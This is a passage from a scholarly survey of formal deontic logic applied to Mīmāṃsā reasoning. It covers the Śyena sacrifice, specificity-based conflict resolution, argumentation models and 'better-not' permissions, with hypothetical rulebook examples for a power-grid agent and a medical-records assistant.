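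The formulas do not include this part of the argument. At w5 a person desires to kill but harms nobody, and so does not violate B in the model. If the decision to kill were already an act of violence, that person would violate B. The contrary-to-duty reading is based on what Prabhākara and his followers wrote about desire, and the model is compatible with that reading but does not establish it.

The answer offers little to someone who already has the desire. In the model, refraining breaks A, performing the Śyena breaks B, and the two remaining worlds break both. If the decision is irreversible, this person cannot return to w1. Once we delete w1 to w4 and keep only the worlds still open to them, the desire holds everywhere and is equivalent to ⊤, so the axiom about equivalent conditions turns A into O(Śyena/⊤). Harm is then unconditionally obligatory while B forbids it, and the contradiction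 returns. The same happens with gentle murder if we treat the killing as settled in every world. Prabhākara's commands are consistent because a person who never acquires the desire can keep them all.

Whether this reconciles the commands depends on what counts as a reconciliation. *Normative reasoning in Mīmāṃsā* (Gulisano 2021) describes a conflict as merely apparent if both commands can be in force in some situation without anyone violating either. World w1 meets this condition only if A is in force for people without the desire. In the formal system it is, since O(Śyena/desire) is true at w1. But Ciabattoni and colleagues make a weaker claim, describing w1 as a state in which no conflicting prescriptions apply.

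They also use w1 to interpret Prabhākara's remark that a prescription concerns what has to be done but "does not say that it has to be done". A related claim is that the Vedas make the Śyena obligatory without impelling anyone to perform it. The Indologist Stcherbatsky dismissed this claim as meaningless in 1926, but it makes sense at w1, because the conditional obligation is true there and nobody has to act on it. TU Wien was referring to this result when it announced that the team had proved Prabhākara right. The proof shows that his position is coherent, not that he read the Vedas correctly, and Kumārila's position is just as coherent in the same model.

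### Kumārila: a method without an obligation

Kumārila accepts w5 as well as w1. In his view, A describes a guaranteed way to get a result, and the only consequence of ignoring it is that the enemy stays alive. Someone who desires to kill can therefore refrain without breaking any binding command, which is what most people would want to tell that person.

His solution also still works without w1 to w4. The operator E has few properties: if an elective act is enjoined, so is whatever it presupposes; equivalent conditions are interchangeable; and nothing impossible can be enjoined. No axiom connects E with obligation or prohibition, so E(harm/⊤) and F(harm/⊤) can both be true.

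But this makes consistency almost automatic, because an elective command can never contradict a prohibition in this logic, whatever the two commands say. The important step is classifying the Śyena as elective, which Kumārila does as an interpreter, before any formula is written. Kumārila and the other authors all called the Śyena elective but disagreed about whether an elective command binds.

### Maṇḍana: commands as information about means

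Since Maṇḍana took every command as information about a means, "If you desire rain, perform the Kārīrī" becomes "the Kārīrī is an instrument for attaining rain". To express this, van Berkel and colleagues separate actions from states of affairs and add a second pair of modal operators. □ₛ means "in every state that can come next" and ◇ₛ means "in some state that can come next". Inside a formula, an action symbol Δ means that someone has just performed Δ. An action Δ is an instrument for a result φ in circumstances χ, written I(Δ/φ/χ), if four conditions hold:

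- □(χ → □ₛ(Δ → φ)). Whenever χ holds, performing Δ guarantees φ.
- ◇χ. The circumstances are possible.
- □(χ → ◇ₛΔ). Whenever χ holds, the agent can perform Δ.
- □(χ → ◇ₛ¬Δ). Whenever χ holds, the agent can refrain from Δ.

An instrument is thus a sufficient means, though there may be others. The last two conditions come from Śabara's discussion of eligibility and require the agent to have a real choice.

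If all commands are statements of this kind, something else has to distinguish a duty from a useful tip. Maṇḍana used bad karma. The logic has a constant P, "bad karma is gained", and a constant R, "bad karma is reduced", and it defines the three types of command as follows:

- Δ is obligatory given χ if Δ is an instrument for R, and not for P, in χ.
- Δ is forbidden given χ if Δ is an instrument for P, and not for R, in χ.
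- Δ is elective given χ if Δ is an instrument for some result φ in χ, where φ entails neither P nor R.

An obligation binds everyone because, according to Maṇḍana, every rational being wants to reduce bad karma.

The Śyena meets the definition of an elective, since its direct result is a death and the statement that someone has died does not logically entail anything about karma. It also turns out to be forbidden:

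1. By B, whenever someone does harm, bad karma follows.
2. By C and D, whoever performs the Śyena does harm.
3. So for someone who desires to kill, performing the Śyena guarantees a gain in bad karma. This is the first condition for being an instrument for P.
4. A already states that the Śyena is an instrument for death, so the desire is possible and the person can either perform the ritual or refrain. These are the other three conditions.
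5. The Śyena is therefore an instrument for P. It is not an instrument for R, so it is forbidden to anyone who desires to kill.

The second half of line 5 requires an extra assumption, because A to D don't rule out that the Śyena also reduces bad karma. The 2021 definition of "forbidden" used only P, so the assumption was unnecessary. The 2022 paper satisfies the stricter definition with a model that contains no reduction of bad karma. The model has three states. In the first, a person desires to kill. In the second, the person has just performed the Śyena, the enemy is dead, and bad karma has increased. In the third, none of this has happened. From any state, either the second or the third can come next.

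So the logic attaches two labels to one act without contradiction. The Vedas do not ban the Śyena by name, and the team treats F(Śyena/desire) as a conclusion a reasoner draws from them.

### From conflicting commands to conflicting desires

The two labels leave open whether to perform the sacrifice, and Maṇḍana settled this by appealing to rationality. The Śyena brings about the enemy's death, which the performer wants, and bad karma, which everyone wants to avoid. He held that bad karma is incommensurably worse than any result is good, so no rational person would perform the sacrifice. Van Berkel and colleagues observe that he resolved a conflict between norms by turning it into a conflict between desires. The logic has no ranking of desires, however, so the conclusion that one should refrain is not a theorem and follows only if we add Maṇḍana's ranking as a premise.

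Maṇḍana's account, unlike Prabhākara's, always leaves the person who desires to kill an innocent option. An axiom of his logic guarantees that whenever an agent could gain bad karma in the next state, the agent could also avoid it, so an act and its omission are never both forbidden. The team supports this with a Mīmāṃsā maxim that the Vedas cannot condemn you both for doing something and for not doing it.

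The stricter definition of 2022 came from a problem with combined actions. The 2021 logic had an axiom that any possible act could be performed without both gaining and reducing bad karma. If shooting someone is forbidden and giving water to a thirsty person is obligatory, this ruled out any world in which somebody shoots with the right hand while giving water with the left. The team dropped the axiom and instead defined obligatory and forbidden acts to exclude any act that is an instrument for both P and R. Shooting while giving water is now possible, but it is neither obligatory nor forbidden. Shooting on its own is still forbidden. It is odd that adding a good deed removes the ban from the combination, particularly in the theory of an author who thought no good result could outweigh bad karma.

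*Sāṅkhya on śyena* (Freschi 2021) compares Maṇḍana's incommensurability with the position of Sāṅkhya, another Indian school. Sāṅkhya authors accepted that Vedic commands may conflict and held that prohibitions always prevail. They applied this to the Śyena and also to the Agnīṣomīya, a rite in which the Vedas prescribe the killing of an animal. No Mīmāṃsā author would accept that conclusion about the Agnīṣomīya. However, the reasoning above does not depend on anything specific to the Śyena. Because B is written as a ban on harm in all circumstances, the same steps imply that killing the Agnīṣomīya animal is an instrument for gaining bad karma. A formalisation faithful to Mīmāṃsā would need an exception in B, which these four statements do not include.

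### Śabara and Veṅkaṭanātha

Śabara argued that the Śyena should be disregarded because the sacrifice itself clashes with the overall purpose of the Veda, whereas for Kumārila only its result does. Van Berkel and colleagues consider Śabara's account hard to formalise, since the Veda does not state its overall purpose. They suggest identifying that purpose from the prescriptions that remain after we remove the local conflicts. But we would need to know the purpose to decide which side of a conflict to remove.

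Veṅkaṭanātha (traditionally dated 1269–1370) is the only one of these authors who thinks people should sometimes perform the Śyena. He read the whole Veda as God's will, so every part of it had to have a purpose. In his view, if someone is determined to kill an enemy, the Śyena causes the victim less suffering and the killer a smaller karmic penalty than other methods. Performing it can even be obligatory if the enemy is about to do great damage. His answer is the closest to "if you kill, kill gently", and it combines Prabhākara's concern with people who have already gone wrong with Maṇḍana's weighing of consequences. In the 20th century, U. T. Vīrarāghavācārya limited the permission to defence against an attacker. Gaṅgeśa, the founder of Navya-Nyāya, had earlier rejected the Śyena because it does more harm than good.

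Veṅkaṭanātha's view led Ciabattoni and colleagues to suggest a use in machine ethics: a self-driving vehicle that cannot avoid hurting people should still have instructions for avoiding the worst outcome. The logic they published cannot supply these instructions because it does not rank violations. Somebody has broken a command in both w6 and w8, but the model does not determine which world is worse.

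### A harmful request under a valid procedure

The following case appears in neither the Mīmāṃsā texts nor the Vienna team's papers, so applying their answers to it is an extrapolation. A software agent runs a power company's network. One rule requires it to disconnect a customer whenever an authorised employee requests this, and another forbids it to harm anyone. An authorised employee asks it to disconnect a neighbour he hates, who depends on a ventilator at home. The request corresponds to the desire to kill, and the disconnection procedure to the Śyena.

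On Prabhākara's account, the procedure binds the agent as soon as the request arrives, so the agent breaks a rule whatever it does. A consistency check on the rules would miss this conflict, because the agent can obey them all as long as nobody makes such a request. Whoever decides which requests the system accepts has to prevent the conflict beforehand. A designer who follows this account would check both that the rules are consistent as a whole and that the agent can obey them all in every condition it may meet.

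Kumārila's account lets the agent refuse, because the procedure tells it how to disconnect someone but declining breaks no binding rule. Declining a harmless request under that procedure breaks no binding rule either, so an agent could blamelessly ignore them all. To prevent this, the company would have to add a binding duty to serve legitimate requests, and then explain why this one is illegitimate.

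Under Maṇḍana's account, the agent would work out that the procedure achieves what the employee wants but also guarantees a forbidden result. It could report both findings and refuse, if its designers had ranked forbidden results below everything else. The weakness of this account is that Δ is an instrument for harm only if harm follows in every next state. If the ventilator has a battery that might last until help arrives, the disconnection is no longer forbidden under this definition. Most of the harm that a machine might do is uncertain in this way. The axiom that bad karma is always avoidable is also a problem, because it excludes the case of the car that must hit somebody.

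Śabara would have the agent disregard a procedure that defeats the purpose of the whole rulebook. A company can write down its rulebook's purpose, though no one can do this for the Veda. Veṅkaṭanātha would have the agent help the employee cut the power with the least suffering if he is going to do it anyway, perhaps after a warning to the neighbour. That may be sound advice when the employee's resolve is certain, but it is the riskiest answer to automate, because an agent that follows it will assist anyone who claims to have made up their mind.

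All of these applications ignore that in the Śyena, the person who wants the death is also the sacrificer, whereas here the employee has the bad intention and the machine performs the act. Van Berkel and colleagues leave agents out of their formulas because Mīmāṃsā philosophers did not deal with interaction between several agents. Prabhākara's explanation, that the duty falls on someone who has already done wrong, does not fit a machine that has only received a message.

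## The specific rule before the general one

In the basic Mīmāṃsā logic, a general duty never carries over to a special situation. Mīmāṃsā authors, however, took a general command to hold in situations it doesn't mention, unless a more specific command conflicts with it. In a standard example, one command directs the sacrificer to pour offerings into the main fire, and another directs him to pour a particular offering into a footprint. The footprint command prevails for that offering, and the other offerings still go into the fire.

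The Vienna team's logicians turned this practice into a proof system. Lellmann, Gulisano and Ciabattoni (2021) applied it to obligations, prohibitions and recommendations (their term for elective commands) in *Mīmāṃsā deontic reasoning using specificity*. They say that Mīmāṃsā authors used such a system but never discussed it explicitly.

### Reinterpretation, priority and option

When two commands seemed to conflict, Mīmāṃsā authors preferred to reinterpret one or both of them. If that failed, they gave one command priority. They treated the two as options only as a last resort. Gulisano explains that they rejected any solution that left a Vedic command without a purpose.

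Reinterpretation removes the conflict altogether. If one sentence prescribes an act in situation β and another seems to forbid it in situation γ, a reader can treat the negative sentence as part of the positive one, which leaves the single command "do this in situation β, except when γ". A permission can also mark an exception, but Mīmāṃsā authors saw no conflict there, because nobody has to use a permission.

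When one command takes priority over another, both remain in place, but the other is suspended where they overlap. For example, a sacrificer recites a hymn of fifteen verses while kindling the fire, but a sacrificer from the Vaiśya class recites seventeen. Someone who doesn't know the sacrificer's class can rely on the general command, and switches to seventeen verses on learning that he is a Vaiśya. An occasional duty likewise prevails over a fixed one because it depends on a particular event and is therefore more specific.

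Specificity is only one ground for priority. Gulisano picks out three more from a list compiled by Kumārila. A command from a higher source prevails over one from a lower source, a command that suspends few others prevails over one that suspends many, and every command must apply in some circumstances. This last principle also justifies the specificity rule. If the fifteen-verse command always prevailed, the seventeen-verse command would never apply. Giving priority to the seventeen-verse command leaves a use for both.

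The option (*vikalpa*) applies when none of these principles can resolve a conflict between commands. If one command prescribes rice for a sacrificial cake and another prescribes barley for the same cake, the sacrificer may use either. Baking two cakes would mean performing the ritual twice, which no command prescribes, and mixing the grains would violate both commands. Mīmāṃsā authors allowed an option only if the two commands apply under the same conditions, have the same rank and serve the same purpose. If the purposes differ, the sacrificer must carry out both commands.

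Gulisano describes two faults in the option. It makes a Vedic command temporarily inapplicable, so someone who ignores the command escapes the usual bad result. It also leaves the decision to a fallible person, who has no principle to justify the decision or to follow next time. The option is tolerable only because the sacrificer who uses rice today may use barley at the next sacrifice, so neither command becomes pointless.

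### Two tests for a duty

Writing every exception into the general rule causes problems, as Gulisano shows with the example of taxes. If citizens must pay taxes but exempt and unemployed citizens must not, the full rule is that citizens who are neither exempt nor unemployed must pay. Every new exception then requires a new version of the rule, and no one can apply the rule to a person without first finding out whether that person is exempt or unemployed.

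The calculus instead starts from a list of explicit commands and a list of facts. For the Vedas, the explicit commands are those found in the text, after translation and interpretation. The facts hold in every situation, for example that performing a sacrifice requires knowledge of the Vedas. One condition is at least as specific as another if it implies the other, given the facts. In the version for obligations alone, O(φ/ψ) follows from the lists if it passes two tests:

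1. **Support.** There is an explicit command O(θ/ζ) such that ψ implies ζ and θ implies φ. No explicit command O(α/β) comes in between, with ψ implying β, β implying ζ, and α incompatible with φ.
2. **Opposition.** For every explicit command O(η/τ) such that ψ implies τ and η is incompatible with φ, there is an explicit command O(χ/ξ) that overrules it. This requires that ψ implies ξ, ξ implies τ, and χ implies φ.

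The support test applies a general command to a special case unless a more specific command blocks it. The opposition test deals with conflicting commands from elsewhere in the list.

Śabara discusses a case that involves both tests. Under a general command, śūdras, members of the lowest class, should not engage with the Vedas. Chariot makers are śūdras, but under another command they should perform a sacrifice, which requires knowledge of the Vedas. The command to sacrifice supports a duty to study the Vedas, and it overrules the general command because "chariot maker" is more specific than "śūdra". Chariot makers should therefore study the Vedas, but the general command still applies to other śūdras.

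A more specific command suspends only the part of a general command that it contradicts. In Gulisano's example, one command is to sacrifice with sour milk. If another command rules out the milk, the duty to sacrifice remains. The calculus achieves this by comparing each explicit command with the proposed duty φ rather than with the whole command that supports φ.

The overruling command must also support φ. Gulisano constructs a list of four commands that would yield both a duty and its opposite if the overruling command only had to conflict with the opposing one. The test does not check whether a further command has suspended an unrelated part of the overruling command. Checking this could require a series of further checks that might never end, and it would leave fewer commands in force, contrary to the Mīmāṃsā aim of giving each one as much effect as possible.

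Both tests require a program to establish that certain things do not follow, for example that being a śūdra does not imply being a chariot maker. Lellmann and colleagues prove that the system is still decidable. According to Gulisano, these checks do not increase the complexity of the underlying logic, because the list of commands is closed and contains no obligations within obligations. For a duty without nested obligations, each test compares at most n² pairs in a list of n commands, or 10,000 pairs for a hundred commands. Each comparison requires answering a few questions in ordinary propositional logic. These can be slow to answer in the worst case, but programs for answering them are well developed.

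### When neither command is more specific

Suppose O(φ/ψ) and O(θ/χ) conflict, both conditions hold, and neither implies the other. Then φ and θ both fail the opposition test. But O(φ ∨ θ/ψ ∧ χ) passes, because neither command conflicts with "φ or θ". Gulisano represents the option this way, as a requirement to comply with at least one of the two commands.

This works well for rice and barley. But if one command prescribes an act and the other prescribes omitting it, the result is a duty to do φ or not to do φ, which nobody can fail to fulfil. Gulisano acknowledges that such results are counterintuitive. The team's 2023 axiom, that nobody has a duty to bring about what is necessarily the case, would exclude them.

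The calculus also produces options more readily than Mīmāṃsā authors did. It doesn't represent a command's purpose or rank, and it doesn't reinterpret commands. Someone has to do this work before drawing up the list, because Gulisano finds that many reinterpretations depend too much on the details of the case to be generalised.

### Three rules for medical records

Imagine an AI assistant that answers requests for medical records from people other than the patient. It has three rules:

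- The general ban: if someone requests a record, send nothing. O(¬send/request)
- The treatment rule: if the requester is treating the patient, send the full record. O(full/request ∧ treating)
- The study rule: if the requester runs a study the patient has joined, send only an anonymised copy. O(anonymised/request ∧ study)

According to the list of facts, sending either version means sending something, and a single reply cannot contain both "the full record" and "only an anonymised copy".

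If a neighbour asks, only the general ban applies, and the assistant sends nothing. If the patient's doctor asks, it reasons as follows:

1. The treatment rule supports sending the full record.
2. The study rule does not apply, and the general ban is less specific than the treatment rule. Sending the full record passes the support test.
3. The general ban applies and conflicts with sending anything, but the treatment rule overrules it. Sending the full record passes the opposition test.
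4. Sending nothing fails the support test, because the treatment rule blocks the general ban.
5. The assistant must send the full record.

Now suppose the doctor also runs the study. The treatment rule and the study rule both overrule the general ban, but neither is more specific than the other. Under the calculus, the assistant must send either the full record or an anonymised copy, but its rules don't determine which.

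A Mīmāṃsā reader would first ask what each rule is for. One serves treatment and the other research, so the doctor may need two replies, one with the full record for the clinic and one with an anonymised copy for the study. The calculus does not produce this solution because its formulas omit the rules' purposes. If the hospital wants a single answer, it can add a rule for doctors who also run the study, which will override the other two because it is more specific.

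A less obvious risk is that adding a redundant rule can weaken an existing duty. Suppose an administrator adds, for clarity, "If a relative requests a record, send nothing," which already followed from the general ban. Before the addition, a doctor treating her own brother would receive his full record, because the treatment rule overruled the general ban. Now the treatment rule conflicts with the rule about relatives, and neither is more specific, so the calculus yields only a duty either to send the full record or to send nothing.

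Gulisano finds the same effect in a variant of the chariot-maker case and notes that the system therefore lacks cautious monotony, the property that adding a conclusion to the premises never removes other conclusions. She compares this to civil law, where a court's decision applies the code without becoming part of it. Anyone maintaining a rulebook for such a system would likewise have to keep the rules separate from the conclusions drawn from them.

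### Default norms in a Western system

In *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning*, Piazza and Sabatini (2025) treat norms as rules of inference and use no operator for obligation. Each rule has a condition, a conclusion and a set of constraints, and it applies if the condition is provable and none of the constraints is. In their opening example, a man who prays ought to wear tefillin (small leather boxes containing verses of scripture) unless it is night. The rule applies unless the facts establish that it is night. A reasoner therefore need not rule out every exception before applying the rule, which removes one difficulty of the tax example.

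Someone has to write the exceptions into the rules. Piazza and Sabatini do this by comparing the obligations pair by pair and adding the specific rule's condition to the general rule as a constraint. In their example, you ought not to kill a dog called Fido, but you ought to kill Fido if he is attacking a child. Once it is established that Fido is attacking a child, the general rule no longer applies.

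Without this step, both duties would survive, because Piazza and Sabatini's logic is credulous, meaning that a conclusion counts if it belongs to at least one extension. An extension is roughly a set of conclusions reached by applying as many norms as consistency allows. One extension would contain the duty to kill Fido and another the duty not to. Piazza and Sabatini also prove that when norms are added, every existing extension either remains or becomes part of a larger one, so a new exception cannot cancel an old duty unless someone also revises the old rule.

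In the Mīmāṃsā calculus, adding the specific command is enough, because the tests compare the commands afresh each time. This is more convenient for a long rulebook that people often amend. The advantage of the Western system is that each rule includes its own exceptions, so a person can see when it applies without looking through the others. When two commands tie, the Mīmāṃsā calculus yields one duty to do either act, whereas the credulous logic yields two separate duties, and no single extension contains both.

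### Is this just *lex specialis*?

European lawyers have the maxim *lex specialis derogat legi generali*, "the special law overrides the general one". Gulisano dates its use at least to the Middle Ages and notes that the same principle is common in artificial intelligence. The Mīmāṃsā version is older, going back to Śabara, but its age does not make it more useful, and a European lawyer would reach the same verdicts in the hymn and footprint examples.

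Mīmāṃsā authors held that an exception had always belonged to the command and that the reader had failed to see it, whereas *lex specialis* is compatible with the view that a legislator made a broad rule and later narrowed it. A perfect reader who knew the whole Veda would need no defaults. *Deontic Concepts and Their Clash in Mīmāṃsā* describes their general aim as resolving conflicts without jeopardising the validity of the text. This aim explains why they preferred reinterpreting commands to giving one priority over another, but it does not change the outcome once a reader has decided that one command takes priority.

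According to Gulisano, many Mīmāṃsā authors did not count a desire among the conditions that make one command more specific than another. Binding obligations always involve at least an implicit desire for heaven or happiness, whereas prohibitions need not involve any desire. If desires counted, obligations would tend to prevail over prohibitions merely because they involve a desire.

The command to perform the Śyena has a narrower condition than the ban on harm. If we enter the two as O(Śyena/desire) and O(¬harm/⊤), and add the fact that the Śyena involves harm, O(harm/desire) passes both tests and suspends the duty not to harm. Under a mechanical use of *lex specialis*, the would-be killer should therefore perform the Śyena, a conclusion that Kumārila, Prabhākara and Maṇḍana all rejected. Kumārila's elective reading avoids it, but if the command binds, as Prabhākara held, the formulas would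 need some way to mark desires as a separate kind of condition.

This restriction would also be useful in a rulebook for machines. "If the user wants the record, send it" is formally more specific than "Send no records", but a designer probably wouldn't want the user's wish to override the ban. A condition such as "the requester is treating the patient" gives a reason for an exception that does not depend on what the requester wants.

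Specificity does not settle every conflict. Mīmāṃsā authors also ranked the sources of duty, with the Veda first, then the Smṛtis, the conduct of people learned in the Veda, and finally those people's inner approval. Western lawyers have a similar maxim that a higher law prevails over a lower one. Their maxim that a later law prevails over an earlier one could not apply to commands that Mīmāṃsā authors considered authorless and immutable. Gulisano extends the calculus with a superiority relation between commands, a device also found in defeasible deontic logic.

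### Debates as networks of arguments

The calculus takes the commands and facts as settled, but Mīmāṃsā authors spent much of their effort disputing them. In 2019, members of the Vienna team and specialists in formal argumentation modelled one such dispute, the debate over widow-burning. They used a set of Sanskrit passages to build a network of arguments, recording who put forward each one. They then translated the network into ASPIC+, a general framework for building arguments from premises and rules, and computed which arguments were acceptable. Brick observes in *The Dharmasastric debate on widow-burning* that scholars studying the custom had made surprisingly little use of Dharmaśāstra, the Sanskrit literature on right conduct.

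In the simplest kind of network, arguments attack one another, and an argument is acceptable if other acceptable arguments defend it against every attack. The 2019 model used an extended kind, in which an argument can also attack an attack. The network can therefore include arguments about priorities.

In the chariot-maker case, for example, one argument is that chariot makers should not study the Vedas because they are śūdras, and another is that they should because they have to sacrifice. The two arguments attack each other. A third argument, that the command about chariot makers is more specific, attacks the first argument's attack on the second. The second argument is then acceptable and defeats the first. If an opponent successfully challenges the argument about specificity, the deadlock returns. In the calculus, however, specificity is a fixed part of the tests, so nobody can challenge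 its use in a particular case.

Building the network still requires interpretation, because someone has to decide what each passage argues and which arguments it attacks. Two scholars may draw different networks from the same text, but they can then compare what follows from each and find the step on which they disagree.

*Getting in the Mind of Medhātithi With the Help of Formal Argumentation* (Freschi and Ciabattoni, 2021) applies this approach to legal commentaries influenced by Mīmāṃsā. Medhātithi, a 9th-century jurist, often considers several solutions to a controversy and adopts one without making clear why. The paper spells out the unstated assumptions in his discussion of corporal punishment and traces how he arrives at one solution. It also raises the question of how much support an argument from analogy can provide, which comparing the specificity of conditions cannot settle.

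## Permission as an exception that is better not used

The specificity calculus does not cover permissions. Ciabattoni, Dik and Freschi find that Mīmāṃsā authors treated every permission in the Vedas as an exception to a more general prohibition or obligation to abstain, and held that abstaining remains preferable even when the act is permitted. They call this a better-not permission. Their 2023 article formalised only the idea of permissions as exceptions, and their 2025 article added the preference for abstaining.

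### Second wives, meat and trades in distress

Sanskrit uses the same verb forms for permissions and obligations, so a reader cannot tell from grammar alone which one a sentence expresses. Śabara discusses a sentence that could mean either that a man should or that he may take a second wife if his first is not virtuous or not fertile. A command has to convey something new, and Śabara assumes that men want to remarry anyway, so he rules out an obligation. Read as a permission, the sentence conveys something new because another text says that a man with a virtuous and fertile wife should not take a second. This is good evidence that permissions are exceptions, but weaker evidence that they are better not used, since Śabara says that one wife is enough but does not compare a man who uses the permission with one who abstains.

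According to Freschi, Kumārila distinguishes a general permission to relax the rules in hardship from a specific permission for a particular act. Someone who eats meat to avoid starving relies on the general permission and risks a minor sanction, which a ritual of expiation cancels. A specific permission removes the sanction altogether. For example, people should not eat at the house of someone initiated for a sacrifice, but the Veda permits it once the host has bought Soma. Kumārila gives two readings of this permission. In the first, it applies only if the guest has no other food. In the second, any guest may eat there without sanction, but a guest who resolves not to eat earns a reward.

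Kumārila also quotes a verse from the *Mānavadharmaśāstra*, a law code, which says that there is no fault in eating meat, drinking wine or making love, but that abstaining brings great results. Ciabattoni, Dik and Freschi cite this verse as evidence for better-not permissions. They also say that, apart from special cases, no norm governs these acts. If so, the verse supports the idea that abstaining is preferable, but not the idea that permissions are exceptions, since nothing bans wine, for example, in general.

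The 12th-century jurist Vijñāneśvara allows a Brahmin in distress to live as a warrior or a merchant, but requires him to perform an expiation once the hardship is over. This permission is specific, so under Kumārila's scheme it should carry no sanction. Freschi leaves open whether the jurists had a different theory or were just less rigorous. The 2025 logic uses one operator for all these cases, so it does not distinguish a permitted act that requires expiation from one that does not.

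### Permitted acts and norm-free acts

Most everyday acts are neither obligatory nor forbidden, nor permitted in the Mīmāṃsā sense. Freschi calls such acts extra-normative, or norm-free. She illustrates the difference with a patient whose doctor tells her, after a heart attack, that she may run two kilometres a day. Her running was norm-free before the heart attack, and the permission gives her less freedom than she had.

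SDL cannot express this difference, because it counts everything not forbidden as permitted. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) calls this weak permission and contrasts it with strong permission, which a code states explicitly. A better-not permission is a strong permission combined with a preference for not using it.

Śabara and Maṇḍana also describe permissions that one person requests from another, such as permission to eat first from a shared vessel at a sacrifice. If the superior agrees, eating first is norm-free. Such permissions require a speaker with authority, so they cannot occur in a text without an author, and the 2025 logic leaves them out.

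One of Freschi's colleagues doubted whether a permission that is better not used is a permission at all. Freschi (2024) replies in *Further notes on Mīmāṃsā permission* that the English word "permission" covers several different things, while Mīmāṃsā authors reserved the usual Sanskrit terms for one of them. Other schools classified permissions differently. Later Nyāya authors, for example, counted elective rituals as permissions because skipping them carries no risk.

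### The six axioms

The new logic adds an operator P(φ/ψ), "φ is permitted given ψ", to Kumārila's logic. Six axioms govern it:

- **P1:** P(φ/ψ) → (F(φ/⊤) ∨ O(¬φ/⊤)). If φ is permitted given ψ, then φ is forbidden in general or abstaining from φ is obligatory in general.
- **P2:** ¬(P(φ/ψ) ∧ F(φ/ψ)), ¬(P(φ/ψ) ∧ O(φ/ψ)) and ¬(P(φ/ψ) ∧ O(¬φ/ψ)). An act permitted under a condition is not also forbidden, obligatory or obligatory to avoid under that same condition.
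- **P3:** (O(φ/ψ) ∨ F(φ/ψ)) → (◇(φ ∧ ψ) ∧ ¬□φ). This is the team's version of "ought implies can".
- **P4:** (□(ψ ↔ θ) ∧ P(φ/ψ)) → P(φ/θ), and (□(φ ↔ ψ) ∧ P(φ/θ)) → P(ψ/θ). Equivalent conditions are interchangeable, and so are equivalent acts.
- **P5:** (P(φ/ψ) ∧ (F(φ/θ) ∨ O(¬φ/θ))) → □(ψ → θ). If φ is permitted given ψ and banned given θ, then θ holds whenever ψ does.
- **P6:** P(φ/ψ) → Pref_ψ(¬φ). If φ is permitted given ψ, then abstaining from φ is preferable given ψ.

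P1 requires a ban with no condition, which is stricter than the principle behind it. In their discussion of the texts, Ciabattoni, Dik and Freschi require only a ban whose condition is more general than ψ.

It follows that nothing is permitted unconditionally:

1. Suppose that P(φ/⊤).
2. By P1, F(φ/⊤) or O(¬φ/⊤).
3. P2 excludes both, so the supposition is false.

Ciabattoni, Dik and Freschi accept that their operator therefore cannot express rights. If the right to vote were a better-not permission, it would be better not to vote. The operator also cannot express permission for both an act and its omission under the same condition, as in "You may have coffee, and you may go without", because by P1 each would then be subject to a general ban.

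That the obligatory is not permitted is part of P2. SDL has the opposite principle, but Mīmāṃsā authors would find it pointless to permit what someone already has to do, because the permission would convey nothing new. The result extends to whatever a duty involves:

1. Suppose that φ is obligatory given θ, and that φ cannot come about without ψ, where ψ is not necessary anyway.
2. By the repaired first axiom for obligation, ψ is obligatory given θ.
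3. By P2, ψ is not permitted given θ.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson holds that a duty to testify implies a permission to enter the courtroom. In the Mīmāṃsā logic, entering the courtroom is another duty.

This is a problem for one application that Ciabattoni, Dik and Freschi propose. In a scenario from the philosopher Zylberman, someone has promised to speak at a conference but withdraws because their daughter needs surgery. They may withdraw, but they still owe the organisers an apology. Ciabattoni, Dik and Freschi say that a better-not permission immediately explains the apology. But a duty to be with the daughter overrides the promise. If fulfilling that duty involves withdrawing, then withdrawing is obligatory and, by P2, not permitted.

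### Comparing worlds with all else equal

A person who drinks permitted wine and harms nobody has not done worse than one who stays sober and commits a murder. The logic therefore compares only situations that differ in the permitted act, as when we prefer a round table to a square one of the same size, height and colour. Pref_ψ(¬φ) has two parts:

- Take any world where ψ holds and the agent abstains from φ. No better world that is otherwise the same has the agent doing φ while ψ holds.
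- In at least one world where ψ holds and the agent does φ, there is a better world, otherwise the same, where ψ holds and the agent abstains.

The Soma case needs three worlds. In w1 the host has bought Soma and the guest does not eat, in w2 the host has bought Soma and the guest eats, and in w3 the host has not bought Soma and the guest does not eat. The norms are O(¬eat/⊤) and P(eat/Soma). The model ranks w1 above w2 but does not compare either with w3, because the host has not bought Soma in w3.

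The definition is weaker than the paper's claim that not doing a permitted act is always better. It guarantees only that abstaining is better in at least one comparison and worse in none. It also contains a technical slip, because it counts two worlds as otherwise the same only if they agree on every formula not equivalent to "the guest abstains". "The guest eats" is one of those formulas, so worlds that differ about eating can never qualify. *Modeling Judicial Discretion with Nuanced Permissions* (Dik and Markovich 2024) compares worlds only on atomic statements, which contain no "and", "or" or "not". If we read the 2025 definition the same way, the Soma model works.

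Lying to save a life shows why the restriction to cases where all else is equal matters. The jurists permit the lie, though the *Mānavadharmaśāstra* prescribes an expiation afterwards. Medhātithi reports that some people took the underlying command as an obligation not to lie, so that someone who keeps it despite the permission earns a reward. Under the restriction, the logic ranks telling the truth above lying only where the victim's fate is the same either way. It ranks neither option higher when telling a killer where the victim is hiding would lead to the victim's death, so a reasoner has to rely on other norms in that case. Freschi makes a similar point about an adult who has to carry a young child a long way during a famine. Abstaining from meat would earn a reward, but the adult can reasonably eat it to keep going.

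### Free choice and Ross's puzzle

"You may have coffee or tea" normally means that you may have coffee and that you may have tea. SDL does not yield this inference, called free choice. Adding it has the absurd result that a single permission makes everything permitted, because in SDL, if φ is permitted, so is "φ or ψ" for any ψ, and free choice then makes ψ permitted. *Is Free Choice Permission Admissible in Classical Deontic Logic?* (2019) traces this "permission explosion" to the principle that whatever follows from a permitted act is also permitted, which SDL shares with many weaker logics.

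The Mīmāṃsā logic has no such rule, and Ciabattoni, Dik and Freschi add free choice in a form restricted to possible acts:

(P(φ ∨ ψ/θ) ∧ ◇φ) → P(φ/θ)

The paper presents a model to show that one permission no longer makes everything permitted. The model violates P3 because it makes an act obligatory under a condition incompatible with that act, but it serves this purpose once its obligations are deleted.

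They admit that one unwanted result remains. Suppose a starving person may eat meat. "Eats meat" is equivalent to "eats meat and kills someone, or eats meat", so by P4 the longer description is permitted too. The free choice principle then implies that a starving person may eat meat and kill someone, provided it is possible to do both.

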